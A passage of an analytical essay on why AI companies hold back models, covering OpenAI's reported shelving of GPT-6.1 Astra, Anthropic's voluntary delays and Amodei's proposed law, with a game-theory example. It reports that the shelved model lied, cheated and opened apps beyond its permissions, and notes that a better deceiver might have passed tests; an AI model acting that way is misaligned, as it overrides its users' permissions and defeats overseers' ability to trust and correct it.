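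The flaw seems to have been tied to the model's main selling point. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) summarizes Jain as saying that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but not if it does so by exceeding its permissions.

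Both views can explain the decision. An optimist would say that holding the model back was sensible product management, because no business wants software that lies to it and opens apps without permission. Someone who shares Christiano's worry would say that OpenAI caught this model because its deception showed up in tests, and that a model that was better at deceiving might have passed.

The decision does differ from OpenAI's conduct in April 2025, when the company gave more weight to good results with users than to its testers' doubts about a flattering update. But the later case was an easier test of the company's willingness to give up commercial gains for safety, because many users would have objected to unauthorized actions, whereas users had enjoyed the flattery.

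The cost to OpenAI is also hard to estimate. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It missed its revenue expectations that autumn after GPT-6.2 had a weak debut, but nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.1 would have sold better. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases, which would mean it is bearing this cost repeatedly.

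### Customers, staff, government or judgment?

If customers drove the decision, companies will hold back only models that customers would dislike. If staff drove it, a company's restraint could end when the people who insisted on it leave.

The most direct evidence concerns staff. Beaumont reports that OpenAI held the model back because its own researchers raised concerns. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman had discussed at a staff meeting earlier that month a voluntary pause with rival companies, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees now consider the companies' strongest unreleased models too dangerous to release.

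No new federal law explains the decision. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. But governments can apply pressure without passing laws. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. OpenAI also confirmed the shelving one day before AI executives met Trump in Washington, though the Journal's report may have determined the timing.

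Altman gave his own reason two weeks before the shelving. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that putting more effort into safety would have a cost, but that it was worth it to maintain confidence in how American companies develop AI. This could be a sincere judgment about risk, a judgment about reputation, or both.

OpenAI may also have had less to lose than usual by withholding its next model, because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the current one. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

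One decision can't separate these explanations, but they predict different behavior in other cases:

| Possible driver | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Customers | OpenAI withholds models with flaws that customers would notice, and releases models with flaws they would like |
| Staff | Restraint weakens when concerned researchers leave or lose influence |
| Government | Restraint follows official requests and is greater where officials can block a release |
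| Company judgment | OpenAI withholds a model that test users love, even when a competitor is ahead |

The last row is the most informative case because holding the model back would cost the most. Outsiders could recognize it if OpenAI published its release criteria in advance and reported how every candidate model did, including how much test users liked it.

An earlier episode that summer involved harm to another company. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards: a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

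OpenAI responded to harm outside its customer base within weeks, while social media platforms took years. This may be because Hugging Face is a single company that could trace its damage to OpenAI, whereas nobody can trace a lost friendship or a skipped vaccination to one feed. OpenAI's response was also limited, since GPT-6 Astra went on sale the following month.

### Why Amodei wants a law

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced voluntary safety measures at Anthropic and asked Congress to require more of the whole industry. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next models' initial training from November to January to improve their security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as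 Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety incident forced the delay.

These steps are evidence that a company can make sacrifices for safety without a law requiring it. They also suggest why Amodei thinks voluntary sacrifices won't be enough. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that leads its nearest rival by three months would lose nearly half of that lead in a six-week delay.

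Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to improve later ones. This is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better ones. Yet Amodei, its chief executive, recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. Amodei said the 14-day period might grow, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

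An invented example shows how this can be rational. Two companies each decide whether to wait 60 days. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, in billions of dollars, including that company's share of the reduced risk.

| | Rival waits | Rival doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 12 | 7 |
| Company doesn't wait | 13 | 10 |

The company earns more by not waiting, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so each ends up with $10 billion when both could have had $12 billion. A $4 billion penalty for not waiting would reduce the bottom row to $9 billion and $6 billion, and both would then wait. Students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok, but won't leave alone, are in a similar position. Meta's settlement follows the same logic, since it tightens Meta's limits on teenagers if TikTok and YouTube accept similar ones.

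Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI* that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, whereas Facebook's fell 4 percent in 2018 when Zuckerberg warned that people might use it less. But Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, and one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of restraint. Investors may also have liked the prospect of rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

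Besides the waiting period, Amodei proposes requiring companies to assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks. An agency could block a model's release, or even its training, if the model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason for wanting legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

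OpenAI made a related argument the same day. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that its own pause had hurt it competitively and that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. It called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In a follow-up post, Parekh points out that OpenAI did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. In the invented example, both companies would still be tempted to break an agreement that carried no penalty.

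David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that compliance is a fixed cost that large companies with one family of models can absorb. He also argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If testing a model costs $20 million, OpenAI would spend 0.04 percent of a year's revenue on it, while a startup with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 percent.

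Sacks's objection also makes Amodei's proposal weaker evidence that restraint is costly. A company might ask for rules because acting alone is expensive, or because the rules would hurt its competitors more. The details of a proposal can help show which motive is more likely. A mandatory wait before using the newest models for AI research would mostly slow the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, so it's a poor way to keep out startups. Testing requirements that applied to small custom models would fit Sacks's description much better.

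Congress could exempt models below a certain level of ability, but it couldn't simply exempt all small companies or small models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, lawmakers had put forward three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law, so American AI companies still decide for themselves how much of the alignment tax to accept.
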